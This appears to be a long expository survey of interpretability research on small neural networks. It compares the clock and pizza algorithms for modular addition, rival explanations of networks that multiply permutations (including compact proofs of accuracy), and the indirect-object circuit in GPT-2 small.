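Multiplication is awkward for a neural network. A ReLU neuron, the kind in these MLP layers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so a layer of them can only add, scale and cut off. Attention can multiply, because the amount that a head copies from each position depends on the inputs. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one transformer with ordinary attention and another whose attention always gave both numbers equal weight, with p = 59. The second network could only average the two points:

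$$\frac{E_a+E_b}{2}=\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\;\sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here E is a number's point on the circle. The average of the points for a and b lies inside the circle, at a distance from the centre that depends on a − b. Its direction depends on a + b, but the angle is half what the answer needs. If the cosine in front is negative, the point lands on the opposite side of the centre, so all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. Finding the answer is like deciding which pair of opposite pizza slices the point is in, so Zhong and colleagues called the method the pizza.

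To finish, the network has to double the angle and ignore the sign. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to make an absolute value. The contribution of one frequency to the logit for c is then approximately

$$\left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos w(a+b-c)$$

This is the clock's term multiplied by the distance from the centre to the average of the two points. Zhong and colleagues prove that a factor of this kind appears whenever a calculation begins with a symmetric weighted sum of the two points' coordinates.

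The factor makes the correct answer hard to distinguish when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. If a = 40 and b = 11, their sum is 51 and their difference is 29. At frequency 1, the clock gives 51 a score of 1 and 52 a score of 0.9943, a lead of 0.0057. The pizza multiplies both scores by cos(29π/59), about 0.027, so the lead shrinks to 0.00015 and almost any noise would hide it.

The network can still get this pair right by using other frequencies. At frequency 2 the factor is 0.999, because doubling the angles brings nearly opposite points together. The constant-attention network relied mainly on frequencies 3, 17 and 44, for which the factors are 0.08, 0.44 and 0.39. If all three had equal weight, the right answer would score 0.91 and the best wrong answers 0.70. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of this network's circles, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and its accuracy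 dropped to zero at particular values of a − b, as the account predicts. With three circles, its overall accuracy was 91.4%. The network with ordinary attention had 100% accuracy with three.

### Two measurements

Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort networks automatically. The first, distance irrelevance, is based on the logit of the right answer for each input pair (a, b). It is the average spread of that logit among pairs with the same a − b, divided by its spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means that a − b nearly determines the logit, as expected if the network uses the pizza algorithm.

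Gradient symmetry compares the effect of slightly moving a's embedding with the effect of slightly moving b's. If the network uses only the average of the two embeddings, both moves have the same effect and the symmetry is 1. In the clock's multiplication, the effect of moving a's embedding depends on b's embedding.

| | Clock predicts | Pizza predicts | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
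| Distance irrelevance | 0.4 to 1 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Gradient symmetry | Well below 1 | Close to 1 | 0.33 | 0.99 |

"The Clock and the Pizza" also reports results for networks trained with attention set anywhere from constant to ordinary. Networks with attention closer to constant gave pizza readings and those with attention closer to ordinary gave clock readings, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, attention had to be closer to ordinary to give clock readings.

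Methods other than the clock and the pizza are also possible. Only about a third of the one-layer networks had circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of the deeper ones did. In some of the others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### Inside the MLP layer

Neither account fully explained how the MLP layer computes its output. Nanda and colleagues showed that the output contains cos w(a + b), but not how the layer's 512 ReLU neurons produce it. Zhong and colleagues gave the recipe with absolute values as an example and reported that trained networks do something more complicated. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues object in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) that listing a layer's output for every input gives no understanding of how the layer works.

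They studied a constant-attention network with p = 59. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency and has a phase φ, an angle that determines which average points activate it. Leaving out the pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency, its input is proportional to cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ). The weight from the neuron to the logit for c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with double the phase. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and the area is one that can be worked out exactly:

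$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

Each neuron supplies one rectangle in a numerical integration. The neuron's phase sets the rectangle's position, and the size of its weights sets the rectangle's width. Four neurons with phases 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° give a score of exactly |cos t| − |sin t| for c = 0, where t is half the angle of the sum, so even the simple recipe is a crude case of this integration.

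On this account, each neuron contributes one thin slice of an estimated area, so ablating it would make the estimate slightly worse. This causal role is unusual because the neuron doesn't hold a part of the answer that one could name.

For the four frequencies in this network, the rectangles' total area was within 3% to 5% of the true area. Yip and colleagues also calculated a limit on the error from the weights alone, without running every input. In this approach, called compact proofs, an explanation is more valuable the less computation it takes to guarantee such a limit. The limits were loose, at 48% to 70%, but below the 100% at which they would be worthless. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Of those 100, 78 clearly showed the doubled phases at every main frequency, and 54 had roughly evenly spread phases.

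He, Wang and colleagues also found doubled phases and an even spread in networks without attention. They describe the result as a majority vote in which the neurons' errors cancel, which looks like the same mechanism under another name. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that random phases can also work, even if each neuron has a separate phase for each input. If the output phase is the sum of the two input phases, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a network.

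Yip and colleagues also ran into a puzzle. When they fitted both formulas to the complete logits of their pizza network, the clock's formula did better, explaining 98% of the variance against 86%. Yet this network's attention was constant and couldn't multiply anything. The explanation is that most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

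When a is 40, b is 11 and the frequency is 1, −cos w(a − b) is 0.999, so the correction is near its maximum where the main term is almost zero. Zhong and colleagues found that the pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance and the clock's about 75%, but they isolated one circle at a time, which would have removed the correction. So logits that follow the clock's formula are weak evidence that a network uses the clock's method.

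### Combining remainders

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. Suppose a number c is below 91 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means c is in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it is in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. Lists like these, whose members are evenly spaced, are called cosets.

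A prime modulus has no factors except 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate cosets instead of exact ones. With modulus 66, a neuron at frequency 11 can respond equally to 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60, which form an exact coset. With modulus 67, the same neuron responds most to 0, slightly less to 6 and 61, and less again to 12 and 55, with the response continuing to fall at further steps of 6. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an approximate coset. In their account, the neurons at each frequency raise the scores of an approximate coset of possible answers, and the network picks the answer whose score is raised at every frequency, because it has the highest total.

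Few frequencies are needed. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies give the right answer a lead of more than δm over every other answer, with probability at least ρ, if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

where n is the modulus. For n = 59, five frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.5, when the right answer scores 5. The number of frequencies in trained networks did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theorem suggests. With modulus 66, the networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. One kind of network was different: MLPs with a single hidden layer and no learned embeddings used every available frequency, and McCracken and colleagues say that they don't know why.

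The proposal covers so many networks partly because its conditions are easy to meet. According to its own appendix, any neuron with a wave-shaped response will be active on an approximate coset. Much of the evidence therefore shows that neurons respond in waves, which was already part of the clock and pizza accounts. The theorem about frequencies also uses the clock's scores, without the pizza's factor, so its guarantee doesn't directly cover pairs like 40 and 11 in a pizza network.

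### Do the two kinds of network differ at all?

An overlapping group of researchers, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally. They start from the finding that a first-layer neuron's input is usually a wave in a plus a wave in b. If the two waves have the same phase, the neurons at one frequency receive only the pizza's average. If the phases are independent, the neurons receive the two points separately. The neurons don't receive cos w(a + b) in either case, so the researchers rule out the clock.

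The theorem assumes much of what is in dispute, because Zhong and colleagues claim in their clock account that attention supplies cos w(a + b). The argument depends on measurements of real networks, some of which are impressive. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the same network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a clock. In the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance in the inputs, and the points formed a disc, as in the pizza account. They also trained 703 networks of each type and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most. The distributions for the two kinds of transformer were about 0.02 to 0.03 apart, on a scale where 0 means identical. Those for two designs without attention, one that adds the embeddings and one that keeps them separate, were 0.26 to 0.29 apart.

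Other results in the same work suggest that the two kinds of transformer differ. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the gradient symmetry measurement, the two were 0.77 apart, which they label a very strong difference in their own table. They still conclude in the text that the two are very close under all metrics. They also report that some neurons receive an extra wave that depends on a + b, but only in the networks with ordinary attention. They describe attention there as a weak non-linearity, which is a small amount of the multiplication that the clock requires.

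The old measurements don't restore a clean division either. The design that keeps the embeddings separate has low gradient symmetry and high distance irrelevance, so both measurements would classify it as a clock, even though it has no attention to do the multiplication. Low symmetry shows that a network is doing something besides averaging, but it doesn't show what that is.

On balance, networks with ordinary attention look like mostly pizza with some multiplication mixed in. Calling them clocks overstates how much they differ from pizza networks, though the two don't appear to use exactly the same algorithm. Nanda and colleagues attributed the multiplication to the attention and MLP layers together, so a network that averages first and reaches cos w(a + b) only in the MLP layer can still fit their description. The claim that the multiplication happens in attention came from Zhong and colleagues.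 The new experiments also used only p = 59, so they don't test the original network with p = 113.

### Rivals and levels

The clock (as Zhong and colleagues define it) and the pizza are rivals because they predict different activations at the entrance to the MLP layer. An interchange intervention could test them there. Suppose researchers run a network with p = 59 on 10 and 20, but replace the activations entering the MLP layer with those from a run on 30 and 0. Both pairs add up to 30. If those activations hold the angle of the sum, as the clock requires, nothing should change. If they hold the average, the pizza's factor at frequency 1 should drop from 0.86 to 0.027, with different changes at other frequencies. A network that mixes the two methods would give a result somewhere between these.

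Numerical integration describes how the neurons carry out one step of the pizza algorithm, doubling the angle. The alternatives to it are therefore other accounts of that step, not the pizza algorithm itself. It would be a poor description of a network whose MLP layer received something other than averages.

The approximate Chinese remainder account is more abstract than the clock or the pizza. McCracken and colleagues call it an algorithm but, in retrospect, place it at Marr's computational level. They also accept that very different clock and pizza circuits might produce the features it needs. An abstract account and a detailed one conflict only if the detailed steps can't be grouped into the abstract ones. Here they can, since each frequency in a clock or a pizza gives some answers higher scores than others, and the final sum combines those scores. A network that had memorised a table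 of answers would be a counterexample to the abstract account.

Evidence for the shared account therefore can't show that clocks and pizzas are the same. The account's generality also limits what it can predict. The pizza account predicts which pairs a network will get wrong when someone removes one of its circles. The Chinese remainder account can't predict this because it doesn't specify the pizza's factor.

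## Multiplying permutations: two published explanations and a third that tests both

The clock and the pizza work because numbers modulo a prime fit around a circle, where adding means rotating. Permutations, which are rearrangements of a list, don't fit on a circle, because the result of combining two of them can depend on which comes first. Two teams trained the same kind of network to combine permutations and published conflicting explanations of how it did so. A third team then found a more complete explanation and tested it by seeing how much they could prove with it about a network's accuracy.

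### Permutations, cosets and representations

The notation 231 means the permutation that sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. Three items have six permutations: 123 (which changes nothing), 132, 213, 231, 312 and 321. Multiplying two permutations means applying the left one and then the right one. If 213 comes first and 132 second, 1 goes to 2 and then to 3, 2 goes to 1, and 3 goes to 2, so the product is 312. The product in the opposite order is 231.

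The permutations 123 and 132 leave 1 in place, and multiplying them together produces only 123 or 132. Mathematicians call a self-contained set like this a subgroup. Sorting all six permutations by where they send 1 gives {123, 132}, {213, 231} and {312, 321}, which are the cosets of that subgroup. (The evenly spaced lists in the Chinese remainder account are cosets too.) Sorting them by which item they send to 3 gives {123, 213}, {132, 231} and {312, 321}. These are cosets of a different subgroup, the permutations that leave 3 in place. Both sortings contain {312, 321}, the set of permutations that send 1 to 3.

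A representation assigns each permutation a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. Every permutation of three items corresponds to a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle with numbered corners, which a 2×2 matrix can describe. Four items work the same way with a tetrahedron and 3×3 matrices, and five items with the equivalent four-dimensional shape and 4×4 matrices. These matrices form the standard representation. The sign representation assigns each permutation one number, 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they don't split into smaller ones. The permutations of five items have seven irreducible representations.

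### One network, three lists per neuron

All three teams studied networks trained on the group S₅, which consists of the 120 permutations of five items and has 14,400 input pairs. The network receives each permutation as an arbitrary symbol and has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, typically 128 of them. If the inputs are x and y, the logit for a possible answer z is

$$f(z\mid x,y)=w(z)+\sum_i u_i(z)\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big[l_i(x)+r_i(y)\big]$$

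Neuron i adds a number for the left permutation, l(x), to a number for the right permutation, r(y), and applies the ReLU to the sum. It then multiplies the result by u(z) and adds the product to the logit for z. The remaining term, w(z), depends only on the answer. Three lists of 120 numbers therefore describe each neuron, and an explanation of the network has to account for the patterns in those lists.

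### Multiplying matrices

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that the network multiplies matrices. On their account, the embeddings turn x and y into the matrices ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies these to get ρ(xy). The output layer scores each z by the trace of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹). Here z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the standard representation, this trace equals the number of items that z sends to the right place, minus 1. The right answer therefore scores 4, an answer wrong by one swap scores 2, and one with every item wrong scores −1. If the matrices are rotations of a circle instead, the same method gives the clock.

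They had several kinds of evidence for this. The traces for the standard and sign representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of their main network, and removing the rest of the logits made no difference to the loss. The embeddings used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, just enough for a 4×4 matrix and a single number. They could recover the entries of ρ(xy) from the hidden layer almost perfectly. When they removed the directions that held ρ(xy) for the standard representation, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 from uniform guessing. Networks trained on six other groups gave similar results.

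The weak point in Chughtai and colleagues' explanation is the multiplication. A ReLU layer can't multiply directly, and they explained how the neurons do it only for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers. For the standard representation, they found the product in the hidden layer, but it made up only 11.3% of the variance in the neurons. Another 76.7% came from ρ(x) and ρ(y) separately, and by their account the output layer doesn't use those terms.

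### Ruling out destinations

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same network and came to a different conclusion. Before the ReLU, each neuron adds a number for the left permutation to a number for the right one. They noticed that these numbers took only a few distinct values, which depended only on which coset of some subgroup the permutation belonged to. S₅ has 156 subgroups, so a computer could try every one on every neuron.

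Their main example is a neuron that combines H₁, the subgroup that leaves 1 in place, with H₅, the subgroup that leaves 5 in place.

| Item j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left value if x sends 1 to j | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right value if y sends j to 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Suppose x sends 1 to 2. If y sends 2 to 5, the product sends 1 to 5, and the neuron's total is 2 − 2 = 0. If y sends 4 to 5 instead, the product sends 1 somewhere else, and the total is 2 + 2 = 4. The total is zero exactly when the product sends 1 to 5.

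Of the 25 combinations of left and right values, five give a total of zero, ten give a positive total, and ten give a negative total, which the ReLU turns into zero. So if the neuron is active, the product doesn't send 1 to 5, but if it is inactive, the product may or may not. A second neuron with all the signs reversed is active in the ten negative cases.

When such a neuron is active, it lowers the logits of all permutations that send 1 to 5, relative to those of the other permutations. Other neurons do the same for other starting points and destinations. Once the network has neurons for all 25 combinations, at least one neuron lowers the logit of each wrong answer, and none lowers the logit of the right one.

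To check that these neurons account for the networks' accuracy, Stander and colleagues removed every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 of their 128 networks and fell to 99% and 98% in the other two.

### Why the same data fit both accounts

The two accounts give a neuron different causal roles. It contributes to a matrix product in the matrix account and rules out a destination in the coset account. But much of the evidence is about what the neurons respond to and what information the hidden layer contains, and the accounts are hard to tell apart on those points.

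Any function of a permutation that depends only on where the permutation sends 1 is a linear combination of entries from the standard representation, plus a constant. H₁ coset neurons therefore look like standard-representation neurons to anyone searching for representations.

The hidden layer would also look the same under either explanation. The product either sends item i to item j or it doesn't, and recording this as a one or a zero for all 25 pairs gives a 5×5 matrix. That matrix is the standard representation of the product with one redundant dimension added. If the hidden layer records which destinations are possible, a researcher can read ρ(xy) off it even if the network never multiplied any matrices. Removing ρ(xy) also removes the information about destinations, so the ablation in *A Toy Model of Universality* would do great damage in both cases.

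The logits don't show which explanation is right either, because the number of items that z sends to the right place equals the trace plus 1. Stander and colleagues prove a more general link between such counts and traces, and conclude that the logits follow the traces because the network is in effect counting shared cosets.

They also looked for evidence that would favour one account, and found no sign of matrix multiplication except for the sign representation, where both accounts agree. Neurons tied to the same coset had similar output weights, with an average correlation of 81.4%. Neurons tied to related subgroups such as H₁ and H₂ often shared a representation, but the correlation between their output weights was about zero. This is some evidence that the coset matters more than the representation. It isn't decisive, because neurons that handled different entries of one matrix wouldn't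 need similar output weights either.

### Causal tests, and a control

Stander and colleagues agreed that observations like these couldn't confirm their account, so they altered the networks in ways that should break the coset mechanism or leave it intact. In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later ran the same tests on 128 networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups of the numbers modulo 53 are 0 by itself and the whole set, so these networks can't be using the coset mechanism.

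| Change to the network | Accuracy on S₅ | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both embeddings | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of the left embedding only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

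The first column of results matches the coset account's predictions. Exchanging the embeddings should break the network, because the left one records where 1 goes and the right one records what goes to 5. Reversing both signs should be harmless, because totals of zero stay zero. Taking the absolute value should help, because a neuron would then be active for all 20 combinations that rule out its destination. But on the networks that can't use cosets, every change had an effect in the same direction as in the first column. The coset account passed tests that could have refuted it, but other mechanisms would have passed them too.

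(McCracken and colleagues hold that networks with a prime modulus use approximate cosets. That wouldn't rescue the tests, since the account of Stander and colleagues depends on exact ones.)

### Corners of a shape

Wu and colleagues trained their own networks and found a pattern that both earlier teams had missed. It involves the shape whose corners the permutations rearrange, such as the triangle for three items. For four items, they could extract the corners of a tetrahedron directly from a network's weights. Each neuron corresponds to an ordered pair of corners, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one direction, a. The circuit's contribution to the logit for z is, up to scaling,

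$$f(z\mid x,y)=-\sum_{b,\,b'}\big(b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\big)\;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[\,b^{\top}\rho(x)\,a-a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\,\big]$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The two parts inside the ReLU are the neuron's left and right values, and the part in front is its output weight. An expression such as b^⊤ρ(x)a is a number that measures how far the direction a points towards corner b after ρ(x) has turned it.

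The formula is easier to follow for five items in the standard representation. Let a₁ to a₅ measure how far a points towards each of the five corners. In the neuron from the table, these numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the corners are 1 and 5. If x sends 1 to j, the left value is a_j, and if y sends k to 5, the right value is −a_k. The formula then reduces to

$$\mathrm{score}(z)=C-\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a_{x(i)}-a_{k(i)}\big]$$

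where C is the same for every z, x(i) is the item to which x sends i, and k(i) is the item that y sends to z(i). If z is the right answer, k(i) equals x(i) for every i, so all five differences are zero and z scores C. If z is wrong, some of the differences aren't zero. They still add up to zero, because the same five numbers appear on both sides in a different order, so at least one difference must be positive. Every wrong answer therefore scores less than C, provided the five numbers are all different. With the numbers from the table, the closest wrong answers lose by 2.

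The right answer's lead over a wrong answer depends only on how the two differ, so the right answer has the same lead for all 14,400 input pairs.

The formula also explains why the absolute value helped. When differences add up to zero, the positive ones add up to half the total of the absolute values. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles every wrong answer's loss, which makes the network more confident. Stander and colleagues had counted this "very strange property" as evidence for cosets over matrices.

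The corner account combines the two earlier observations. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's left or right list has the corner form if and only if it both belongs to a single representation and is constant on cosets. The new parts are how a neuron's three lists relate to one another and how the neurons fit together. The neurons share the direction a, and every pair of corners contributes with equal weight.

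The corner account also explains why networks learned the standard representation more often than another that also uses 4×4 matrices, a question *A Toy Model of Universality* had left open because the other representation performs better for weights of the same size. On this account, the standard representation needs five corners and therefore 25 neurons, while the other needs ten corners and 100 neurons. The largest representation needs 20 corners and 400 neurons, and none of 50 training runs produced it.

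*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* explains part of this structure theoretically. It proves that, in a similar network that squares its totals instead of applying a ReLU, training almost surely drives each neuron towards a single representation. The neuron's left and right lists then determine its output list up to scale, a relation Wu and colleagues had observed. Because the theorem deals with one neuron at a time, it doesn't explain why different neurons would share the direction a. Which representations the network learns depends on the random starting weights, as with the frequencies in modular addition, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still discover them only after training.

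### Turning an explanation into a proof

Since causal tests couldn't decide between the accounts, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs, the method that Yip and colleagues applied to modular addition. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which turns an explanation into a program that takes a network's weights and returns a guaranteed lower bound on its accuracy. The program should need little computation and give a bound close to the true accuracy. A program that always returns 0% is fast and never wrong, but its bound is useless. Computation is limited because a program could otherwise run the network on every input and get the exact accuracy without using any explanation of how the network works.

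Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has one attention head, which attends about 3.4 times as strongly to a number as to the number just below it, and copies what it attends to. Running all 16.8 million inputs takes about 140 trillion operations and gives an average accuracy of 99.92%. A program that checks the attention and the copying separately takes about 34 million operations and guarantees at least 95.31% accuracy. Programs that rely more on the explanation need about 2 million operations, but the best of them guarantees only 70.2%.

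The guarantee falls because a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. In effect, the proof ablates the unexplained parts by replacing them with the most damaging values, instead of zeros or averages.

Wu and colleagues' program for the corner account works in four steps:

1. It receives labels that assign each neuron to a representation and a pair of corners, and uses them to build an idealised network that follows the formula exactly.
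2. It calculates the right answer's lead in the idealised network. The lead is the same for every input pair, so one run is enough.
3. For each input pair, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of those right.

Wrong labels can't push the bound above the true accuracy. They lower the bound because they produce an idealised network that is too unlike the real one.

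On 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. (The times leave out the search for the labels. Wu and colleagues ran that search several times for each network and kept the labels that gave the best bound.)

Neither of the earlier accounts led to a useful bound. Wu and colleagues wrote a program for the coset account, and it returned a bound of 0% for every network. The coset account requires the left and right values to cancel in the correct cases, but it doesn't specify how far from zero they should be in the other cases, and it specifies almost nothing about the output weights. The program had to use the worst case for both, and the resulting lead was too small to outweigh the possible error. The matrix account doesn't explain how the ReLU neurons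 multiply, so it offers no obvious shortcut through the hidden layer.

### The networks that failed

The bounds for the corner account were close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Wu and colleagues examined the failures and found that 45 of the 100 networks differed from the account in at least one of two ways.

In some networks, the neurons didn't share a single direction a. The formula then doesn't simplify, and the right answer isn't guaranteed to lead by the same margin for every input pair. These networks had higher losses and larger weights than the others, which suggests that training had found a worse solution.

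In other networks, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that these networks approximate the full sum using only some of its terms, the way the neurons studied by Yip and colleagues approximate an area.

The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks with neither fault and 50.4% for all 100, as one would expect if the 45 faulty networks all scored zero. Yet those 45 also multiply permutations almost perfectly, so nobody has fully explained how they do it. The same faults affected 48 of 100 networks trained on permutations of four items and 78 of 100 trained on the even permutations of five.

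Every network that Wu and colleagues examined, including the faulty ones, had neurons that each belonged to a single representation and were constant on cosets. The earlier observations therefore hold for more networks than the corner account does, but they explain less about each one. The failures also show why the method is useful, since someone who had looked only at the neurons' lists would have had little reason to suspect that nearly half the networks work differently.

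A bound of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a bound of 95% is in its favour, because someone has to translate the explanation into a program and the translation may be clumsy. Wu and colleagues accept that their program for the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A tight bound also doesn't prove that an explanation is the only one, because a different description of the same weights might support an equally good proof.

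### Reasons to prefer one explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the disagreement between the matrix and coset accounts and ask what would be a good reason to choose between them. They use the philosophy of science to list explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Accuracy is one, but it isn't enough, since a complete list of a network's weights is perfectly accurate but doesn't explain the network well. They think simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary matter most when choosing between explanations.

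Simplicity could mean the number of things an explanation mentions, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that would generate it. These measures can rank explanations differently, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability researchers haven't settled on one. The matrix account is probably the shortest to state, but only because it skips the hardest step. The compact proofs approach doesn't reward this omission, because it measures simplicity by how long the proof takes to run, and leaving out a step makes the bound worse.

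An explanation is hard to vary if changing its details would make it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this idea from the physicist David Deutsch and define it as a local maximum of

$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where E is the explanation and k(E) is its complexity. Small edits to a hard-to-vary explanation make it fit the data less well or make it more complicated without enough improvement in fit. The coset account is easy to vary. If the values in the table were 9, 3, 1, −5 and −8, with the opposite signs on the right, they would cancel in all the same cases and the account would fit just as well. The corner account requires the same five numbers to turn up in every neuron of the circuit. A network can violate that requirement, and some did.

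Fruitfulness is an explanation's success with data that weren't available when it was proposed. The corner account comes closest to this in explaining why networks tend to use one set of 4×4 matrices rather than another. Earlier work had already reported this tendency, so the account didn't strictly predict it, but Wu and colleagues didn't build the account to explain it. The account also does well on unification, another virtue on the list, because it implies both of the observations that the earlier teams had treated as rivals.

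By these standards, the corner account is the best of the three for the networks it fits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that compact proofs are a promising way to judge explanations in general, but their endorsement isn't independent because Jaburi helped develop the corner account.

### Can the proofs scale?

For groups, the speedup should grow with the size of the problem. With a fixed number of neurons, running every input takes time proportional to the cube of the number of permutations, while the program for the corner account takes time proportional to the square. Five items have 120 permutations and six have 720, so if the networks fit the account, the speedup should be about six times as large for six items.

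The method is much harder to apply to large language models, mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. Every component has a little activity that no explanation covers and that looks like noise. If nobody knows how the noise in one component combines with the noise in the next, a proof has to assume the worst case. The assumed error can then grow quickly from component to component, even when the real error stays small. The networks trained on S₅ have only one hidden layer, yet Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound on the loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as on whether it is right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe scaling the method to much larger models as an open problem.

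A proof also needs an exact definition of a right answer. Multiplication has one, but most of what people want from a language model doesn't. Researchers could define a right answer for a narrow behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the correct name, but they would still have to bound the effect of everything else in the network.

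## Naming the indirect object: how roles were assigned to attention heads in GPT-2 small

Completing a sentence with the correct name is one of the few language-model behaviours with a definite right answer. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues made such sentences from 15 templates and a list of 100 names. Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

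A simple algorithm solves the task. It finds the names, discards any name that appears twice, and outputs the one left. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads carry out these steps, and sorted the heads into seven classes. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero. A head "attends" to the words it copies from.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Proposed job |
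|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | First "John" | Record which word came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and of which position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by another route |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
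| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | Copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of the name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Varies | Copy the name if the name movers are missing |

In the example, the previous token heads mark "went" as the word after "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads find the first "John" directly, and the induction heads find it through the mark on "went". The S-Inhibition heads carry the resulting signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy "Mary" to the output.

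### Path patching

To trace the circuit backwards from the output, Wang and colleagues had to find out which heads affect a given part directly. Ordinary patching can't show this, because a change to one head also changes every later head that reads from it. They introduced path patching, which holds the other heads still:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on the same sentence with three unrelated names, and store both sets of activations.
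2. Run the original sentence again, but give the head under study its activation from the other sentence and fix every other head at its original activation.
3. Record what the receiving part, such as a later head, would compute from this.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, overwrite only the receiving part with the recorded value, and see how far the gap between the logits falls.

A later head can receive information through its query, keys or values. It compares the query, computed at its own position, with a key for each position it could attend to. It attends most where the two match and copies the value from there. Path patching can target the query, key or value separately, which shows whether one head influences where another attends or what it copies.

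### The evidence for each role

The evidence is strongest for the role assigned to the name movers. Path patching showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 directly raise the right name's score the most. On average they gave 59% of their attention to the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues then calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So these heads copy whichever name they attend to, even if it is the wrong one.

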